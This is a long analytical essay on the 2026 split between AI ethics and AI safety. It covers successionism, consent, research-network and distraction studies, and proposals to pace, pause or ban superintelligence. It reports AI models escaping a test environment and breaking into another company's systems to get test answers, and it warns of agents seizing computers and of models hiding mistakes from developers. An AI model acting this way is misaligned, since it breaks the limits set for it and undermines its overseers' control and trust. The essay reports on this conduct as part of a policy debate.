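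In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing left to do. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took this as a call to replace our species, although Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to people afterwards.

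In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) distinguishes two groups who look forward to posthumans. AI successionists would hand the world to machines. Others, including most people in the TESCREAL movements, want posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, perhaps with their minds running on computers. Torres worries that criticism of the first group draws attention away from the second, even though biological humans could disappear either way.

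The difference between being killed by a machine and choosing to become one matters more than Torres allows. If everybody freely made that choice and nobody suffered, then on an equivalence view there would be nothing wrong with the end of biological humanity. To object, Torres would need to argue that the choice wouldn't really be free, or rely on a further-loss view, on which our species is valuable for its own sake.

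### Hendrycks's charge against utilitarians

Dan Hendrycks, who organised the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, argues in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026) that utilitarians at AI companies are more dangerous than accelerationists. The essay concerns total utilitarianism, the theory that people should maximise total well-being and count every sentient being's happiness equally. Hendrycks argues that if machines could turn each unit of energy into much more pleasure than people can, the theory would require us to give the machines everything.

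One of Hendrycks's examples is a paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman that discusses a compromise in which such machines receive 99.99% of resources and people keep 0.01%. Hendrycks compares the human share to a terrarium. Whether that share would be enough depends on the total being divided. It would be a billion stars in Bostrom's supercluster, but nearly everyone would starve on 0.01% of today's economy. Hendrycks worries more that people who considered humanity worth 0.01% would choose the machines if they couldn't have both.

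He doesn't claim that anyone at an AI company wants people to die, and accepts that perhaps none of them would endorse it. He imagines the public voting to keep humans in charge, and some utilitarian employees thinking this will waste a magnificent future. Those employees might then release an AI that could take control, knowing that this might eventually lead to extinction.

Hendrycks's evidence that such people exist is thin. He cites a personal guess by the researcher Andrew Critch, who thinks roughly one in ten AI professionals would accept the end of humanity because they expect AI to be morally better than people, and roughly one in twenty because they expect it to be fitter to survive. He also lists marriages and a shared house that connect Anthropic staff with founders of effective altruism, but these ties don't show what anyone would do if human survival conflicted with the happiness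 of machines. Total utilitarians also have a reason of their own to be careful, which Bostrom gave in 2003.

Hendrycks is more convincing when he says that a theory most people reject shouldn't decide everyone's future. That holds even if the theory is correct. But he then suggests that the US government could block the influence of "utilitarian insider threats" once AI can do more of the companies' research. A government that judged employees by their moral philosophy would be dangerous too. It would be safer to bar any employee, whatever their beliefs, from releasing such a system alone.

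He recommends a different theory, Eigenism, which weights concern for others by how closely connected they are to you. This fits the way parents feel about their children. But people have often used concern for those closest to them as an excuse for neglecting foreigners or other races, and impartiality has helped people see what was wrong with that. Someone can remain impartial and still reject human replacement by holding that people have rights that no amount of happiness elsewhere can override.

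### Power, self-government and consent

AI ethicists have objections to a working superintelligence that don't depend on the risk of extinction. One is that a machine that does what its owner wants gives its owner power. A dictator today needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can desert or go on strike. If machines did their work, the dictator could ignore these people. Solving alignment would make this danger worse, because an owner has to control the machine to use it to control other people.

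Some people on the other side share this fear. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from an Oxford centre known for its work on longtermism, includes repressive and long-lived dictatorships among possible AI catastrophes. Hendrycks reports that Tom Davidson of the think tank Forethought has argued that one person taking over the world might be worse than an AI doing so.

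The scientist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it gives people, whether or not a machine goes rogue, because it makes other dangerous technologies easier to create. If one group controls it, that group may rule everyone else. Giving it to everyone wouldn't solve the problem, because a single murderous person may then be able to kill millions. A society would need institutions that could prevent both outcomes, and alignment research doesn't supply them.

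Even if a superintelligence's owners were kind and nobody misused it, people could still lose the ability to govern themselves by handing over one decision after another, as Tegmark warned at the Munk debate. Some safety researchers call this enfeeblement, according to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* Each step might be sensible. A town might let the machine plan its buses, then its budget, because it does both better than the council, but after two generations there may be nobody left who could tell whether the budget was good.

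The philosopher Matthew Adelstein, whom Hendrycks quotes, would hand over control to AIs capable of moral reflection because he thinks they are more likely than people to get important moral questions right. They may be, but a neighbour who gives you better advice than you could give yourself doesn't gain the right to run your life. People already delegate many decisions to others, such as judges and central banks, and remain self-governing as long as they can understand roughly what is happening and take the power back. A superintelligence that worked as intended might preserve that ability, but only if its makers intended it to.

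Those makers have not asked for the rest of us to consent. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who, unlike them, asks first. The driver offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Altman, who runs OpenAI, has imagined someone outside the industry objecting, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" Bostrom's comparison with surgery supports the same objection, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission, however good the odds.

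It matters who decides, because a gamble that is best for one person can be bad for others. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that people who care only about their own survival should accept riskier gambles than is right for humanity as a whole. An ageing executive who hopes to live for centuries may have a personal reason to hurry that a healthy 20-year-old lacks.

Häggström concedes that if each of the world's 8 billion people had a veto, nobody could undertake any project that affected the whole world. He asks instead for democratic consent, after elections in which AI is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!* he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree. He wants consent even for a superintelligence that works as intended, because it could disrupt every kind of work and transform society.

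A majority vote wouldn't settle everything. If 60% of people voted to take a 5% risk of extinction, the other 40% would face it against their will, as would children too young to vote. A vote for a ban would also bind people who disagreed, including dying patients whom a superintelligence might have saved. But a later vote could lift a ban, though too late for those patients, whereas no vote could undo an extinction, or perhaps a dictatorship.

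## What the split has done to research and public attention

Häggström wants voters to understand AI before they decide whether anyone may build a superintelligence. Their understanding depends partly on which dangers researchers study and journalists write about. Many ethicists believe talk of extinction has drawn researchers, money and attention away from present harms. Others worry more about the quarrel itself, which may keep apart people whose work overlaps.

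### How separate the two groups are

Roytburg and Miller measured the separation by who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, most of them on machine learning or language technology. They drew up 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking", and 102 for ethics, such as "algorithmic bias", and found 11,831 papers that matched at least one. A language model then screened the titles and abstracts to remove irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. When two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

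Roytburg and Miller classified a paper as pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They found 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. They classified authors the same way, by combining each author's papers, and mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

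Their main result concerns homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Imagine three safety researchers, Ana, Ben and Cat, and three ethicists, Dev, Eve and Fay. Within each trio, everyone has written a paper with everyone else, which makes six collaborations. Cat and Dev have also written a paper together. Six of the seven collaborations are within one field, so homophily is 86%. If all six people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, it would be about 40%, because only 6 of the 15 possible pairs share a field.

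In the real network, 83.1% of collaborations were between specialists in the same field, a measure called homophily. Safety specialists did 73.5% of their collaborating with each other, and ethics specialists 68.2%. These percentages are consistent with about 47 of every 100 collaborations being within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between the two. By the same arithmetic, only about half of collaborations would have been within one field if specialists had chosen partners at random, so they work with their own field more than chance would predict.

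But those 100 collaborations don't include authors who have worked in both fields, and such authors make up 51% of the 4,564. The 83.1% therefore seems to describe only specialists and omit the people most likely to connect them. If a seventh researcher, Gus, worked on both subjects and wrote papers with Ana and Eve, homophily in the small network would still be 86%. The 51% is a generous count, especially for prolific authors, who have more chances to use a stray keyword. Even so, the two fields are less separate than the 83.1% suggests.

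### Who holds them together

In the small network without Gus, every chain of co-authors from a safety researcher to an ethicist passes through Cat and Dev. Without them, nothing would connect the two trios. Roytburg and Miller looked for researchers in the same position. They write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. In their detailed results, however, the figure is for authors, not papers, and the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics.

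Roytburg and Miller also ran a check that makes this reliance on a few people much less striking. They kept the network as it was and assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. The best-connected 5% still carried 86.4% of the chains, so nearly all of the concentration comes from a few researchers writing with a great many others. Roytburg and Miller also report that removing the 100 best-connected authors cut the share of chains carried by the top 1% from 58% to zero, but that share also fell to zero with random labels.

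The share of specialist pairs linked by a chain of at most five collaborations is a better sign of a gap. For pairs of one safety specialist and one ethicist, the share was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. It was even lower for pairs of ethicists, at 15.0%, so part of the apparent gap between the fields comes from ethicists being poorly connected to each other.

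The network also reveals little about what researchers believe. The safety keywords include "AI robustness", so someone who helps a program recognise blurred photographs may count as a safety specialist without having any opinion about superintelligence. The study did not ask researchers whether advanced AI should be built. They may write together despite disagreeing about that, or agree on a ban without ever having met. Roytburg and Miller also did not compare safety and ethics with other pairs of neighbouring fields. Researchers with different training who attend different conferences seldom write together, even when they have no quarrel.

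### The distraction argument

Ethicists' most common complaint about AI safety is that it distracts from present harms. Roytburg and Miller call the result they fear "deferred justice", in which marginalised people have to wait for fair treatment until someone has dealt with a speculative danger. One can set out the argument in four steps:

1. Attention, money and lawmakers' time for dealing with AI are limited.
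2. Talk of extinction uses some of them up.
3. Without that talk, they would have gone to present harms.
4. Present harms deserve them more.

Therefore people should talk less about extinction.

Evidence can test the third step most directly. Häggström points out that the effect could go either way, since a frightening story about AI may make people pay more attention to everything about AI. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends 100 hours a year on AI, 80 of them on present harms. Then extinction gets into the news and takes up half of the committee's time on AI. Present harms get 30 fewer hours than before if the total stays at 100, and 20 more if it doubles. The break-even total is 160 hours.

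Critics also say that talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms less directly, by attracting investment and sparking excitement that draws attention away from them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rush to develop AI then made people worry about extinction. It also questions whether more investment necessarily reduces concern for present harms, since companies worry about harms that damage their brands. But it accepts that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could well be a distraction.

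### What experiments show about the public

The largest test so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* by University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, to keep the style consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter.

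The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the headlines affected ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

| What people rated about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | After correction for the number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Clear rise |
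| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No clear effect |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | No clear effect |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No clear effect |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No clear effect |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline fall |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No clear effect |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and that many tests will produce some striking results by chance. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. Participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophes, whichever headlines they read.

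This is good evidence that reading a few stories about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias, but weaker evidence about the effect of months of such stories. Participants could also give every danger a high score, whereas an editor choosing a front page or a minister choosing a bill has to prioritize. And participants thought a catastrophe would matter about as much as present harms if it happened, which suggests that the scores are only a rough guide to how people compare harms of different sizes.

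In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes was more cautious than the article's title, saying that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the finding as evidence about individuals, which leaves open the effects on funding and regulation. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding from the same experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

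An earlier and much smaller survey points the same way. Friedrich, in *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals?*, asked 82 students about both kinds of danger and varied which came first. Students who had just answered questions about AI safety were more supportive of policies against AI bias than the others. The opposite order had no clear effect. Students who worried more about one danger also tended to worry more about the other, but the correlation was weak (0.28). Friedrich did the project in four weeks for a course on AI governance. With about 41 students in each group, the survey could reliably detect only fairly large effects, so it could have missed a modest distraction effect.

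Warnings about extinction may be a poor way to hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction haven't mobilised people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger with their own lives. Concern rises more when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction probably isn't distracting people much from other issues, and campaigners against superintelligence might do better by talking about the issues ethicists raise.

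### What happened to attention and money

The experiments can't show what editors, officials and donors did. Häggström cites a December 2023 review in which Erich Grunewald looked for signs of distraction in the months after that spring's open letters. Grunewald examined new policies, Google searches, prominent ethicists' Twitter follower counts, grants, and the parallel case of environmentalism. Most of the evidence counted against distraction.

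Ethicists' followings on Twitter grew at least as fast as before. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. The clearest evidence that existential risk drew attention away from present harms was Britain's AI Safety Summit, where three of the four round tables about risk were on subjects related to existential risk.

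In Grunewald's statistical model of the search data, greater interest in existential risk was associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and fewer searches for copyright. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that nothing unmeasured affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year as eventful as 2023.

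Comparing AI ethics before and after the spring of 2023 has a deeper weakness, because ChatGPT had already made everything about AI more prominent. Suppose that ChatGPT alone would have led the committee in the earlier example to spend 200 hours on AI, 160 of them on present harms. If talk of extinction raised the total to 250 hours but half of them went to extinction, the committee would spend 125 hours on present harms. That is more than the original 80 but 35 fewer than it would otherwise have spent. Nobody can observe how the year would have gone without the open letters, so growth in AI ethics is compatible with some distraction. The growth does rule out the worst fear, that ethicists would lose their audience and funding outright. Grants also take months to arrange, so a change in donors' priorities might not have shown by December.

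Grunewald came to think the question wasn't worth much more argument, because people's answers depend on how large they think the dangers are. Häggström agrees that the reality of the danger matters most. Time spent on preventing superintelligence from killing everyone is hardly a distraction if that could happen, but it is wasted if the danger is imaginary, even if nobody would have spent that time on bias. The fourth step of the argument therefore depends on the dispute it was meant to avoid.

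The conclusion is also about what people should discuss rather than what they should build. An ethicist who opposes AGI might even welcome some distraction if fear of extinction led governments to stop companies from building it.

### Who asks whom to be quiet

Häggström found that calls for the other side to stop taking up attention came overwhelmingly from ethicists, though he had expected them from both sides when he began writing about the conflict. The safety researchers he talks to almost never object to work on bias or privacy, but they are annoyed when told that their own subject is harmful and that they should drop it. Häggström mostly sides with AI safety, and he relied on reading and conversation rather than a systematic count.

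In Bristow and colleagues' summary of each side's grievances, ethicists reply that safety advocates have more money, recruit students more effectively, and have placed sympathetic people where they can shape how governments respond to AI. They add that some ethicists suffered professionally for raising concerns at companies that now spend heavily on safety, and that others heard safety advocates dismiss their concerns as "pet issues". People with more money and better access can ignore their rivals and don't need to ask them to be quiet, so the lack of such requests from safety researchers may be a sign of strength as much as of tolerance.

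The ethicists have a good case that the imbalance exists, at least in charitable money, though some safety advocates deny it. Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, a publication it mainly funds. In about two years, this one donor had spent as much on advanced AI as ten foundations together had promised, without setting a date, for work on present harms.

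The funding gap between AI safety and AI ethics doesn't show that safety took money from ethics. Effective altruists first became known for funding things like malaria nets, and if they hadn't become afraid of AI, many would probably have kept buying nets rather than paying for audits of hiring software. If their AI grants took money from anyone, it may have been people at risk of malaria. Ethicists have a stronger complaint about competition for ministers' attention and talented students, because ministers have little time and a student usually pursues only one career.

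### Careers and research topics

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes a hypothetical computer science student who worries about the ethical consequences of what she is learning to build. She joins a student group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds related online forums, and decides to spend her career reducing the risks of AI. She ends up building large language models at a technology company. Ahmed and colleagues say many people take a path much like hers. Someone who might have become a critic of the industry goes to work for it, and this matters more to the question of whether to build AGI than newspaper headlines do.

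The student is invented, and the paper doesn't count how many people follow each path. It does explain how one path could become common, with the community's forums, career advice, forecasts, prizes and research each drawing people into the others. Money can suddenly speed this up. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many of the community's projects through a fund that collapsed with his company later that year. The community survived, and applications to MATS, a leading training programme for safety researchers, have since risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer.

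A community this close-knit can concentrate on a few topics, such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the surge of interest in it misguided and blamed the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers. Researchers in language technology complain that newcomers rediscover existing methods because they rarely take part in the usual conferences. When the AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at those conferences, a typical answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

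Ethicists have tried for years to make automated decisions understandable to the people they affect, so some of the duplicated work probably overlaps with theirs. But most of these problems come from safety researchers' distance from universities in general rather than their quarrel with ethicists. That distance also has advantages, such as faster publication. A conference may take three months to publish a result, which is a long time when companies release new models every few weeks.

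Much safety research takes place outside this community. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) sorted 383 papers by the kind of risk each addressed. They chose the papers from nearly 2,800 candidates after searching two academic databases in November 2023 and following up references from 11 influential papers. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training images or damaged data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, and existential risk was only part of that group.

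Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that people who equate AI safety with preventing extinction ignore most of the field, and may drive away engineers who want to make AI reliable but don't share that fear. The claim about most of the field follows partly from how they searched. They looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in academic databases, which contain a lot of engineering research, and left out the forums where people discuss extinction most. A search of LessWrong would have given very different results. Still, they show that many people work on safe AI without belonging to either side. The conflict between ethicists and people who fear superintelligence may make them think they have to choose.

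### Attempts to work together

In 2021 the policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the two groups make "incompletely theorized agreements", an idea they took from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In such an agreement, people settle what to do without settling why. An ethicist and a safety researcher could both want outsiders to be able to inspect a company's models, one to look for discrimination and the other for hidden goals. *We are fighting a shared battle*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also calls for a broader coalition, claiming that the two kinds of harm require broadly similar action.

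An incompletely theorized agreement survives a dispute about building AGI as long as the agreed action makes sense whether or not AGI should be built. Inspection meets this condition because its results are useful both to people who want to improve a system and to people who want to stop it. A licence to build AGI doesn't, because the two sides disagree about building it. A ban could also be an agreement of this kind, but only until someone proposed lifting it.

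Bristow and colleagues suggest five ways to bring people together:

- give different departments of an institution responsibility for different harms;
- form collaborations across disciplines;
- test disputed claims with evidence;
- say so publicly when the other side is right;
- let the public take part in decisions.

The first four don't require anyone to agree about AGI. A ministry can have one office for discrimination and another for catastrophes, and both can do their jobs well without anyone deciding whether a company may build a superintelligence. Evidence helps too, but people who accept the results of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on the distraction argument can still disagree about whether extinction is a real danger. Public participation is the only one of the five that could settle whether to build, and only if someone asks people that question. A company can ask thousands of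 people how its chatbot should behave without asking whether it should build the next one.

Roytburg and Miller want researchers to share tests and methods. They suggest a benchmark that a model would pass only if it both resisted attempts to get around its safeguards and treated different groups of people fairly. Researchers could agree on what to test but might disagree about what a pass means. Someone who wants to build AI safely would take it as a reason to release the model, while Gebru and Torres would see a list of things that went right in a system with no defined purpose. Shared methods should last longer than shared tests because researchers could use them without agreeing on what anyone should do next. For example, a technique for finding out what a model has learned might reveal that it guesses applicants' race from their addresses, or that it hides its mistakes from its developers.

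The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) aims to get the two fields to work together. Roytburg and Miller presented their study at its second conference, in 2026. They praised the association for bringing the fields together, but noted that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics into separate tracks. They recommended sessions that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, and review panels drawn from both fields. People who disagree about AGI can easily attend the same conference, because attending doesn't commit them to building or banning it. Co-authorship patterns a few years from now will show whether the conference has changed how they work.

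## How AI safety divided over pacing, pausing and banning

Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano both helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, and ten years later both feared that people might soon lose control of AI. But in November 2026 Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wanted companies to slow down without stopping, while Christiano, by then on OpenAI's board, called for a pause. Others in the safety community wanted a ban.

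### Four kinds of restraint

The names of such proposals can mislead, so it helps to ask what would have to stop under each one and what would allow it to start again.

| Kind of restraint | What stops | What allows it to restart |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Nothing as a whole, though developers take longer over each step | Nothing needs to, because work continues |
| Pause | Some current development, such as training the largest models | A date or a named condition |
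| Conditional ban | Building superintelligence | Stated conditions |
| Permanent ban | Building superintelligence | Nothing |

A pause can be more disruptive at first than a ban on superintelligence, even though it sounds milder. A pause stops work already under way, whereas the ban forbids something nobody has built, so a government could pass one without closing any projects that year. The names can also be misleading about how long a restriction would last. A conditional ban is permanent in practice if nobody can meet its conditions, and so is a pause that politicians keep renewing.

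### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, went further when it launched a new campaign on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

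The signatories want the prohibition "not lifted before" these conditions are met. Governments could still keep it afterwards, so someone who wants a permanent ban can sign too. Scientists would also have to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, not just that it could be. A safe design wouldn't be enough if the company most likely to use it was careless.

Public buy-in is a different kind of condition because it concerns who may decide. The institute's 2023 signatories objected to leaving such decisions to unelected tech leaders but didn't make public approval a condition for resuming. The new condition is close to what the ethicists who replied to them wanted. According to a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the existing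 lack of regulation.

It is harder to say what would have to stop. The institute describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but a developer may not know beforehand whether a training run will produce that. The 2023 letter had avoided this problem by naming GPT-4 as the limit. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz signed the statement and defended it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He read it as forbidding any project with a substantial chance of directly producing a superintelligence. He pointed out that anyone who thought superintelligence was many years away should expect the prohibition to have little effect until then.

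Hardin (2026) quotes Stuart Russell in the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, as saying that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a request for adequate safety measures. Russell has a point, since nobody describes drug approval as a ban on new medicines. But a drug company may make a medicine and try it on volunteers before regulators approve it, while the signatories want to prohibit development itself. And public buy-in isn't a safety measure. By the two tests the proposal is a conditional ban, and in the same announcement Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that experts "want to ban it".

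By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, once President Trump's strategist, to President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and included evangelical leaders, Prince Harry and five Nobel laureates. Their aims differed. Yoshua Bengio spoke of how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", while the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called building it immoral and "completely unnecessary". If the statement's two conditions were ever met, they would probably disagree about whether to build it.

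Few of the prominent signatories are known mainly for AI ethics. The clearest example is Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who teaches ethics and advises the Pope on AI. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who had signed the 2023 letter, also signed this one. The announcement does not name Gebru, Bender or Margaret Mitchell, but it names so few signatories that their absence doesn't show whether they refused. The institute had moved somewhat towards their concerns by listing the loss of work, liberty and dignity before extinction. It still didn't mention the workers and data that they had accused it of ignoring in 2023.

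The critics Mowshowitz answered objected from the opposite side. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, wrote that he would have stayed silent if the signatories had said that people should never build superintelligence. He worried about the first condition because he couldn't see how research would proceed under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised because he had assumed the condition was a concession to people like Ball. But Ball had identified a real problem, because scientists need evidence to reach a consensus, and some of that evidence may come only from work the prohibition would stop.

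Tegmark replied that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a good defence of signing a short statement, but it doesn't answer Ball, because inspectors can recognise a child in a factory without first working out how to make factory work safe for children.

### From the July statement to Amodei's essay

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from a way to slow or temporarily pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules.

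The next month OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of the answers to the test. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A copy of the list posted by akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows that nearly a quarter of the original signatories were anonymous.

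By the first test, the statement restrained nothing. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause" but wanted the ability to slow down later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). People who disagreed about when to slow down could therefore agree that someone should develop a way to do it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained why they were asking a government. Many of the people building AI had come to think it might need a slowdown, but no company could realistically slow down alone.

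Jacob Coxon had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September he resigned publicly, accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said people at OpenAI hadn't fully grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Safety researchers had used this argument since OpenAI's founding to justify having careful people build advanced AI, but Coxon now considered it an excuse.

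Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly supported much of what he said, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior the employees were, the more they worried.

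Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, and other experts would give very different figures. His remark about the missing plan matters more, because it undermines the argument for having careful developers build advanced AI, and he works at a company founded on that argument.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon's resignation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet's computers. He proposed three steps:

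1. Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei stated that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying them to make later models safe, he argued, would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. By 2026, he thought, models were good enough to learn from, and an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. His argument supports waiting to slow down until systems resemble the dangerous ones, an option Grace had considered in 2022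 without reaching a verdict. But the delay he wanted would be of little use if companies recognised too late when to slow down.

Other company heads quickly agreed. Sam Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI too, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis thought the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. But they had committed to much less than the headlines suggested, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could hold back what they developed, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. Holding back releases may protect the public from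 misuse, but it does not stop a model from escaping its developer's own computers, as happened in July.

### Christiano's pause and Anthropic's delay

Evaluators from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic that autumn. They concluded on 5 November that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping. The report alarmed many safety researchers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano, speaking for himself rather than for OpenAI, as saying there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. He called for a pause until alignment and security were much better, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Most safety researchers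 still thought such disasters were years away. Outsiders couldn't judge the evidence well, because Anthropic had removed the most important data from the report, saying the data would help competitors.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. No incident had prompted the delay, which was meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Amodei called the delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage from his announcement.

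By the two tests this was a pause, but a small one. A single company had stopped one stage of work on one model, and it would start again when it was satisfied with its own preparations. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the research group that Kokotajlo heads, estimated that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of six weeks. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, but a short delay makes sense because Anthropic continued its smaller experiments and its rivals didn't stop at all.

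Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* also objects that only Anthropic knew the original date. The newsletter's author accepts that the company probably did move it, because Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. But a rival deciding whether to slow down too would want better evidence, which Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to supply. Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators had less than full access in practice, because companies also want to protect their trade secrets.

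### Is slowing down enough?

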